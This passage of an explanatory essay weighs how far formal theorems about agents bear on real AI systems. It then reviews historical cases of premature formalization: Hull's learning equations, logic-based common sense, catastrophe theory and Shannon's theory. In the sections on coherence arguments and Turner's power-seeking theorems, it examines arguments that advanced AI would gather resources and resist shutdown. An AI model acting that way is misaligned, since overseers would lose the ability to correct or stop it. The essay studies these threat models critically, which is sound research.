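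One person can act on such a leaning, but a government has to justify its choice to people who start from other theories. If all the theories favour the same decision, the government doesn't have to settle which is right, as with the forecasting tournament's two medians. Otherwise, it has to defend the theory behind its number rather than just cite the number.

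## What theorems about agents establish

Researchers have proved theorems about what rational or capable agents must be like, and people have used some of them to argue that advanced AI will seek power. A theorem is exact about the objects in its definitions, such as an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Anyone who applies it to a real AI system must also assume that the system resembles those objects closely enough, and the proof does not test that assumption.

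Surveyors make a bridging assumption when they apply Pythagoras' theorem, which holds exactly on a flat plane, to the curved surface of the Earth. For a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are each 10 km long, the theorem gives the third side to within about 3 mm. When those sides are each 1,000 km long, the error is about 3 km. The proof is equally valid in both cases, and surveyors know when to rely on the result because they know the shape of the Earth. Researchers know much less about how far a trained AI system departs from an ideal agent.

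### Consistent preferences and utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms to prove a theorem about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities.

| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
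| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both (and likewise for any other percentage) |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7. The axioms guarantee an exact point of indifference, so in principle someone could measure the outcome's utility to any number of decimal places.

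Some AI safety researchers argue that advanced AI will satisfy these axioms because an agent that violates them can lose things it values and get nothing in return. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes someone whose preferences among three cities are circular, so they keep paying for taxis from one to the next. According to this argument, a capable AI would avoid such losses and would therefore act as though it maximized a utility function. Proponents often add that a utility maximizer would probably gather resources and resist shutdown.

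In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that none of the theorems people cite has this implication. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losses. Arguments about losing bets, like the one about the two catastrophe tickets that together cost $103, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. "Money pump" arguments do concern preferences. They are meant to show that an agent that violates an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but they rest on further assumptions that may be false.

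Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend this way. Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might have no preference, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If you had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made you prefer the egg. An agent with preferences like these has no exact utility for some outcomes. It might have no preference between the third outcome above and any lottery with a 55% to 80% chance of the best, so giving the third outcome a utility of 0.7 would be spuriously precise.

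A money-pump argument for completeness works as follows. An agent can take an egg and a dollar now, or move on to a choice between an album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so it might move on and then take the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After passing up the egg and the dollar, it would take the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can plan ahead.

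Elga rejected a similar plan for the two ticket offers because the second choice has the same consequences whatever the agent did earlier. But he was asking what perfect rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking what AI systems will do. Developers might train a system to follow the policy whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

Some critics say Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and use the term for any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. That usage is reasonable, but the argument that AI will maximize utility still requires complete preferences. A stronger reply, from a commenter on *There are no coherence theorems*, is that Thornley would need more compelling arguments against completeness and against other ways of deriving the losses. Thornley has shown that the existing arguments have a gap, but hasn't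 shown that advanced AI will have incomplete preferences.

Even an agent that satisfies the axioms need not be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives a 1 to exactly what the agent does and a 0 to everything else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what follows, and argues that agents still face pressure to pursue goals. An agent that keeps paying for trades that return it to where it started has a reason to change, so the arguments may support a claim about the direction of the pressure, the least precise kind of claim on the scale, but they don't show how strong the pressure is.

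### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about shutdown by a different method in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, set by a reward function. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns at least as much reward as any other. They then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

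A graph with two forks is enough to show what they count:

start → off

start → on → A or B

The agent can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or B. Suppose only the long run matters, and the three final states carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1. These rewards can be assigned in six ways.

| Reward for off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Optimal choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
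| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Turner and colleagues prove that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between two other final states. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three states, and staying on is optimal in four of them. "Most" in the theorem refers to a majority of this kind. With 99 final states to choose from after staying on, shutdown would be optimal in one case in 100. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state while survival keeps thousands of possibilities open, so most rearrangements favour staying alive.

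They define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from it across many reward functions. If each reward in the small graph is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of "off" is 1/2. The power of "on" is 2/3, because the agent can pick the larger of two rewards.

These fractions are exact, but the count gives every rearrangement the same weight, however likely developers are to produce it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose training produced each of the two orders that favour shutdown 45% of the time, and each of the other four 2.5% of the time. The agent would shut down 90% of the time, although only two of the six orders favour shutdown.

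The count also depends on how someone draws the graph. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland had eight states in the small graph, eight of the ten final states would be harmless and the majority would reverse. If such counts predicted behaviour, developers could make an AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, which would make the number of states a poor guide to its behaviour. People therefore have to justify how they divide the world into states before they can use the count to predict anything.

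Resisting shutdown also falls far short of taking over the world. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of our goals, yet most of us wouldn't rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we value other things too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone. Their theorem can't settle this because it covers a single agent and its environment.

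In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their result requires only that the decision-making process be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal redirects it towards different outcomes. Even an agent that considers a few random plans and picks the best one qualifies.

Turner considers this version more relevant to real systems and has criticized the original for treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. In practice, reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the trained system may pursue something else. Turner has also written that a critic was right to call it misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and that ignoring this criticism was a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that make plans to serve goals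 of their own. The bridging assumption is then that a trained system chooses its plans this way and could easily have ended up with a different goal. Only evidence about training can establish that assumption.

### An error bound for world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that gives the size of its own error. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The environment must be finite, unchanging and fully visible to the agent, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives goals that require up to *n* steps in a set order, and on every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Anyone who can observe its choices can then calculate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

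√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. In a simplified version, pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. An experimenter tells the agent to make the door open either at most 40 times in 100 presses or more than 40 times, and to signal beforehand which it is aiming for. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. The experimenter repeats this with other thresholds. If the agent's choice switches at around 60, the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.6, even though the agent never states it.

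The bound resembles the standard error of a failure rate, with *n* − 1 in place of the number of trials and an extra factor of √(2/(1 − δ)). If the agent handles goals of 101 steps with δ at 10%, the bound for a transition that happens half the time is about 0.075. With 10,001 steps it falls to about 0.0075.

Like test counts, the guarantee is much less informative for rare events, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. With 101 steps, the error bound for a transition with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value would require an agent that can handle goals of about 222,000 steps.

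Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely on some goals however long they trained it, so δ was 1 and the theorem's bound was infinite. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and the experiment used only one small artificial environment.

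*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. The remaining bridging assumption is easier to test than Turner's, because developers can measure how often an agent achieves long goals. However, δ is defined relative to the best possible agent, and developers would usually have to estimate that agent's success rate.

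The phrase "world model" can also suggest more than the theorem proves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the phrase for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

### Safety proofs relative to a model

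An extracted world model could be used to check an AI's plans before it acts. Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme, depends on such models. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a system needs a world model, a safety specification of what must or must not happen, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification within the model.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, and the specification is that the temperature stays below 200 °C. The model only has to describe what could affect the temperature. Where engineers are unsure, they can make conservative assumptions. If they know only that a pump delivers between 80 and 100 litres a minute, for example, the proof has to hold for every rate in that range.

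Now suppose the verifier proves that, within the model, the chance of overheating in a year is at most one in a million. If there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, such as a technician who disconnects a sensor, the proof supports only

chance of overheating ≤ 0.02 + 0.000001

which is about 2%. A proof a thousand times stronger would make no practical difference. The engineers would have to improve the model, and for a reactor they have physics and long experience to help them. For an AI that writes software for millions of people, they would need a model of how those people behave and a definition of harm that a program can check. The proposal allows a verifier to use several world models at once, which helps if at least one of them is close to the truth.

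*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the wider literature, concludes that we can't infer safety from a model's predictive accuracy alone, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning, execution or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from a capable agent, but their bound is weak for rare events, and a one-in-a-million guarantee depends heavily on such events.

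For general-purpose agents, this kind of guarantee is still a research goal in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision for the next generation of agents, which would learn formally analysable models of their surroundings. It points to early results, including world models whose error researchers can measure and learning methods that guarantee safe improvements. Proofs are most useful where engineers can write a narrow specification and test the model that the proof relies on.

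### How precise a theory of rationality can be

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical theories of idealized agents in order to understand and align AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, has been closely associated with it. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned its prospects in "Realism about rationality", an essay named after the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely on evolutionary fitness but can't write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness.

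Shah thought Ngo had identified a real disagreement but stated it differently. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Shah asked whether any theory of rationality is "sufficiently precise to build hierarchies of abstraction". A programmer who writes *x + y* relies on a programming language, which relies on machine code, which relies on logic gates. The programmer can ignore the lower levels because they almost never fail. If the levels were less reliable, their chances of failure would compound, as doubts about the separate claims in a safety case do.

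Shah's argument has three premises. First, people can use an imprecise theory to draw conclusions one level above it, but rarely two or more. Second, real general-purpose AI is at least two levels above theories of ideal rationality, because those theories would first have to change how people do machine learning. Third, those theories will always be imprecise. Shah had only weak confidence in this argument and did not dismiss imprecise theories altogether. For example, evolutionary theory directly supports the warning that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

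Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that high confidence doesn't have to come from precise predictions. In computer security, engineers try to rely on a few assumptions that are each very likely, rather than on an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions still have to describe the system people build, and that an imprecise theory makes such assumptions hard to state or trust.

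Another participant pointed out that computers keep working when some transistors fail, because designers allow for a known amount of failure. On this view, people can build on an imperfect theory if it comes with error bars. Shah doubted that theories of rationality would have error bars narrow enough to be useful, and noted that theories of how neural networks generalize mostly didn't have them.

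The bound from Richens and colleagues is an attempt at such an error bar, and it partly answers Shah. It gives a usable figure for common transitions when its assumptions hold, but no finite figure for the agent in their experiment. Turner's theorem has no comparable error bar, because it describes what holds for a majority of rearrangements without estimating how often trained systems will differ from that majority.

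Ngo has since moved close to the view that the 2018 essay criticized, and now thinks researchers should treat fields such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. Some defenders of agent foundations never expected exact predictions. *Something like realism about rationality* quotes one who expects the work to help in a general way with many kinds of failure, including ones nobody has foreseen. That benefit is hard to measure, so it is hard to tell whether the work is succeeding. Shah accepted that the case for theory is stronger if developers must get advanced AI right the first time, since they would have fewer chances to learn from experiments.

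### Formal work without numbers

A formal argument can be useful without producing a number, because people have to state their assumptions to prove anything. According to Thornley, the claim that agents must maximize utility to avoid exploitation seems to come from a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who overlooked the completeness axiom. The error survived for more than a decade, although anyone could have found it by reading the axioms. Once completeness is stated as an assumption, developers can ask whether the systems they train satisfy it.

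Proofs can also expose contradictions. Suppose a company's guidelines tell its chatbot to put honesty before kindness, kindness before obedience, and obedience before honesty. If the chatbot has three possible replies, each serving a different value, the guidelines rule out every reply in favour of another. The company can prove its guidelines are inconsistent without measuring how much the chatbot values anything, and more test data would not fix the inconsistency.

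A single counterexample can refute a general claim. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, so the link between power and optimal behaviour holds only under certain conditions. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for immediate goals and makes the same choices whatever the transition probabilities are. Nobody could recover a world model from its behaviour, so competence alone doesn't require one.

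The good regulator theorem of 1970 proves, under strong assumptions, that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but the "model" in the theorem is just that rule, so a controller that did the same thing in every situation would count as having one.

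## Theories formalized too early in psychology and AI

Psychologists and AI researchers wrote exact theories of minds decades before anyone proved theorems about advanced AI. Some committed to equations or axioms before settling what the terms meant or how to measure them, a mistake known as premature formalization. Well-known examples are Clark Hull's theory of learning, the attempt to express common sense in logic, and the use of catastrophe theory in the social sciences. Claude Shannon's theory of communication was also just as abstract when it appeared, but it succeeded.

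### Hull's equations for learning

Hull (1935), in *The Conflicting Psychologies of Learning*, complained that psychology had split into a dozen rival schools. If all twelve disagreed on a point, at least eleven had to be wrong. Hull hoped to end such disputes by deriving numerical predictions from postulates and testing them in experiments, mostly on rats. His *Principles of Behavior* (1943) set out sixteen postulates.

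One of them describes how a habit grows. In the revised version that Hull published in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), it reads

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

where H is the strength of the habit, N is the number of rewarded trials and *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.03, ten rewards bring the habit to about half its maximum strength, twenty to three quarters and thirty to seven eighths. Each reward closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the first one adds the most.

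To find how strongly an animal tends to respond, Hull multiplied habit strength by four other quantities:

E = D × V × K × J × H

D is drive, such as hunger. V depends on the intensity of the signal, K on the size of the reward, and J on the delay before the reward. Each of these had its own fitted curve. Nobody can observe E or H directly, so further curves linked E to things an experimenter can record, such as how quickly the animal responds. If a prediction fails, a single experiment can't show which of the five factors is wrong.

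When a deduction failed and a law seemed to be missing, Hull looked in the literature for an experiment that varied one factor. He then plotted the results and fitted an equation to the curve. He admitted that such data were usually defective, but used them as a first approximation. In his last postulate, he conceded that the "constants" differ between species, between individuals and even within one animal at different times. A value of *a* fitted to one group of rats therefore can't be relied on for another.

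The historian John Mills (1998), in *Control*, used Hull's letters and diaries to show how little evidence Hull had. Hull's belief that larger rewards build stronger habits rested on two studies, and he told his collaborator Kenneth Spence that one of them had used "far too few animals". Spence pointed out that most learning curves in conditioning experiments were S-shaped, with slow progress at first. Hull had reached the same conclusion in 1934, but he kept the equation in which the first reward adds the most. In 1938 he wrote that "hardly a single postulate" was fully substantiated and that the book could wait no longer.

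By then other psychologists were finding contrary results. Hull held that a reward most strengthens the actions closest to it, which would explain why rats speed up as they approach food. He confirmed the speeding up in a 1934 experiment. But in 1939 Drew put equal amounts of food in every section of a runway, so that no section was far from a reward, and the rats still ran faster towards the end. The speeding up also disappeared when the rats had one trial a day instead of five. Hull took these results seriously, but he responded by restating his position and turning for a while to another part of the theory.

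Hull's theory eventually failed at numerical prediction, which he valued most. According to Mills, a later critic found Hull's logic consistent but saw no basis for the values of his constants, so Hull could not make the predictions he had promised. In 1954 Sigmund Koch published a very long critique that went through the theory's variables and argued that Hull had not tied them firmly enough to observations. Even Spence admitted in a letter that he couldn't follow parts of Hull's last book. The school effectively ended when Spence died in 1967 (Timms 2018, *In praise of dead behaviourists*).

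Hull published his first paper on the system in 1929, so the programme lasted nearly forty years. For much of that time, Spence and his students made Hullian research dominant in American experimental psychology. Rival theories could explain many of the same results, including those of Edward Tolman, who thought rats form mental maps of a maze, and Kurt Lewin, who gave expectations a central role. Mills thinks Hull's side won for social rather than intellectual reasons. The system's apparent precision probably helped. Hull noted in his diary that people are impressed by "the mere external appearance of rigor" and resolved to remember this when he wrote up the system.

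Still, Hull's programme was more than propaganda. He argued in 1943, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L*, that a clear formulation, even a wrong one, leads to the right one faster than a vague statement does. By 1949 he had partly dropped one postulate as empirically false and rewritten nearly all the others. As with the reactor study, parts of the work lasted longer than the totals. Greeno and Bjork (1973) saw the mathematical learning theories of the 1950s and 1960s as continuous with Hull's work. The idea that each reward closes a fraction of the remaining gap also survives in the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which many psychologists still use.

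### Common sense as axioms

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed writing an AI's knowledge of the world as statements in formal logic, from which it could deduce what to do. They immediately ran into what they called the frame problem. If a robot moves a red cup to a shelf, an axiom can state that the cup is then on the shelf, but nothing in the logic implies that it is still red, so someone has to write that down too. With 100 actions and 100 properties, there could be 10,000 statements to write, nearly all of them about properties that an action doesn't change.

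Hayes went further in his "Naive physics manifesto" in the late 1970s, urging researchers to write out much of what people know about everyday objects and liquids before working out how a program would use it.

To deal with the frame problem, logicians developed rules for assuming that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott tested these rules on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The obvious conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, but the rules equally allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait and Fred to survive, because each version contains one exception to the assumption that things stay as they are. The logic was exact, but it did not capture the ordinary idea that earlier events cause later ones.

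McDermott had been a leading supporter of the approach, and Reichgelt (1987) lists him among the logicists. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott argued that researchers could write down knowledge separately from its use only if much of thinking were deduction, and that most of it isn't. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and concludes that somebody drank the soda is guessing at a cause that the cup doesn't logically imply. He examined the defences of the approach, found them all inadequate, and reluctantly concluded that researchers had to start by writing programs.

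The journal printed replies alongside the paper. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared McDermott, not quite seriously, to a disillusioned Communist or a defrocked priest. Others thought he had criticized logic too gently. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) compared him to a child who has good reasons to stop believing in Santa Claus but doesn't want to.

McCarthy gave the most substantial defence in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He wrote that his group had already produced two systems that solved the problem of Fred's death, and that research on such reasoning was less than ten years old. He agreed that deduction is only part of thinking, but he considered it an essential part. Suppose you drop a barometer from a roof and time its fall at three seconds. Physics gives the height as ½ × 9.8 × 3², or about 44 metres, but you first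 have to use common sense to choose that formula and decide that it fits the situation. McCarthy thought researchers would have to understand both steps, and so acknowledged what is called the bridging assumption in theorems about agents.

He defended logic as "the only game in town", but admitted that nobody had a sufficiently general formalism and that even toy worlds still posed serious problems. He also thought Hayes had chosen the wrong framework. In other notes from that time, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he was optimistic but warned that solving all the problems might take a long time.

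Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, accepted most of the critique but wanted to keep specifying systems before programming them. He proposed specifying preferences and plans as well as beliefs. But he thought most known formal concepts were inadequate for describing minds, which is a good reason not to specify too much too soon.

Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, gives the most detailed account of the harm. He credits the logicists with showing the importance of what an AI knows and how it represents that knowledge, but argues that their interest in deduction then distracted them from this. They neglected reasoning from examples, analogy, probability and rough guesses that a thinker later corrects. In his view, their theory of meaning also failed whenever an AI's beliefs contradicted each other. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a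 system that believes a shop is both open and closed on Sundays can deduce that the Moon is made of cheese. People often hold contradictory beliefs without drawing such conclusions. Birnbaum thought it was too early to define "knowledge", just as it had been too early to define "life" a century before.

McDermott's critique appeared eighteen years after the 1969 paper, and some researchers kept writing axioms for decades afterwards. McCarthy had said that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't logic in disguise. Language models, which learn most of their common sense from text, are a strong candidate for such a method. Logic has done very well where people already agree on the concepts, and computers now use it to check mathematical proofs and chip designs.

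### Catastrophe theory

The mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory to classify the ways in which a smooth change in causes can produce a sudden change in effects. In the 1970s Christopher Zeeman applied it to dogs that suddenly attack, stock market crashes and prison riots. Most of these models used a surface called the cusp, which can be written as

x³ − bx = a

where *x* is the behaviour and *a* and *b* are the causes. If *b* is negative, *x* changes smoothly as *a* rises. But if *b* is 3 and *a* rises slowly from a low value, *x* creeps up to −1 and then, when *a* passes 2, jumps to 2. Lowering *a* back to just under 2 doesn't undo the jump. *x* stays high until *a* falls to −2.

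Isnard and Zeeman used this shape to model war. As the threat from an enemy and the cost of fighting rise, public opinion splits into hawks and doves, and a government that follows opinion may suddenly switch from peace to war. They called their examples modest and hoped that social scientists would develop the idea. The idea attracted a good deal of interest, and the US Office of Naval Research used its psychology, mathematics and statistics budgets to fund Johnson and Lacher's review of the field, *Catastrophe Theory*.

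Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, took the war model as their main example. They objected that such models are meant to explain sudden changes but only restate that they occur. If a modeller assumes that opinion splits into two camps with nothing between them, a jump from one to the other follows without Thom's theorem.

The theorem also gives less information than the equation suggests. It establishes the shape of the surface only near one point, and only up to smooth stretching of the axes. If someone relabels threat levels of 2 and 3 as 4 and 9, the surface is still a cusp. The theory therefore couldn't predict how great a threat would start a war, because nobody had an independent way to measure threat.

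Physicists have used the same mathematics very successfully, for example to classify the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool. They know the laws that light obeys and can measure where the lines fall. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blames much of the hostility to catastrophe theory on simple applications that were never meant for statistical testing, and proposes versions that researchers can fit to data. Social scientists lost perhaps a decade to enthusiasm for the original models, far less time than psychologists spent on Hull's. The backlash may also have harmed their work, if it discouraged them from studying real sudden changes with better versions of the theory.

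### Shannon's theory and his warning

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon addressed the narrow problem of how to reproduce at one place a message chosen at another, leaving aside what the message means. Engineers had been working on this problem for decades, and he built on earlier results by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley.

Shannon measured the information in a source by its entropy:

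H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible symbols. If a source sends four symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, its entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol. Giving every symbol a two-digit binary code uses 2 bits. Coding them as 0, 10, 110 and 111 uses an average of exactly 1.75, and Shannon proved that no code can do better. (The pretraining loss of a language model is a close relative of this quantity.)

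Shannon also proved that a good enough code can make errors on a noisy line as rare as anyone likes without slowing communication almost to nothing. This surprised engineers, because it had seemed that very rare errors would require such a slowdown. Suppose a line flips one binary digit in ten at random. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority cuts the errors to about one in 36, but it also cuts the speed to a third. Better codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes on this line while carrying up to about 0.53 bits of message per digit sent, and no code can do so at a higher rate. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that the theory shed about as much light on the communication engineer's problem as anything could.

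People in other fields soon adopted the vocabulary. According to Pierce, many of those who first wrote about the theory didn't really understand it, and most papers on it up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work. Shannon objected in an editorial, "The Bandwagon" (1956). Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his warnings that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology or economics. Shannon expected some of the theory's ideas to be useful in other fields, but only after the slow work of forming hypotheses and testing them.

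The psychologist George Miller reported such a test the same year. If short-term memory held a fixed number of bits, people would remember far fewer words than binary digits, because a word carries more information. But people can repeat about nine binary digits, which is 9 bits, and about five words, which is about 50 bits if each word comes from a list of a thousand. Memory seems to be limited by the number of familiar units, not by bits. The same formula works for telephone lines, but an experiment could show that it didn't apply to short-term memory.

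### What separates the success from the failures

| Theory | Did people agree on the main concepts? | Could they measure the central quantities without the theory? | Did it have early successes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull's theory of learning | No | Rewards and running speeds, but not habit strength | Yes, in some experiments with rats |
| Common sense in logic | No | No | Yes, in simplified worlds |
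| Catastrophe theory in social science | No | Rarely | Few |
| Shannon's theory | Yes, among engineers | Yes | Yes, but codes close to the limit took over forty years |

Early success is a poor guide to whether a formal theory will hold up. Hull correctly predicted that rats would speed up near food, and logic-based programs could plan how to stack blocks, but neither result carried over to harder cases. Shannon's theory did hold up, even though engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to his limit until the 1990s.

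Agreement on concepts isn't always necessary, though it does separate these four cases. In the 1860s Gregor Mendel explained inheritance in peas by pairs of hidden factors, without knowing what they were. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones in one generation, close to the three-to-one ratio his theory implied. It also implied that a third of the plants grown from round seeds would produce only round seeds, and 193 of 565 did. Mendel's factors were as invisible as Hull's habit strength, but anyone could count the peas, and the theory had no constants to adjust when a count didn't match.

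Independent measurement therefore looks like the best of the three tests, especially when a theory makes more predictions than it has adjustable parts. Hull could measure many things, but his theory had so many curves and constants that he could usually repair it after a failure.

We can't estimate how often early formalization fails from these cases, because they are remembered for being dramatic. Historians rarely write about a theory that its author dropped after one paper, and students learn the successes as plain facts rather than as examples of early formalization. There is also no list of fields that stayed verbal for too long. We therefore can't use these cases to calculate the odds for a new attempt, such as the current mathematical work on agents. It is also hard to say what psychologists would have achieved without Hull, since Tolman and Lewin kept publishing throughout.

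Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Drew's contrary results came four years before *Principles of Behavior*, but they didn't necessarily mean that Hull should have stopped there. For about sixty years, Newton's theory of gravity seemed to account for only half of a slow rotation in the Moon's orbit. In 1749 Alexis Clairaut found that the error was in the calculation and that the theory gave the right answer. Astronomers could settle the matter because they could measure the Moon's position without relying on the theory.
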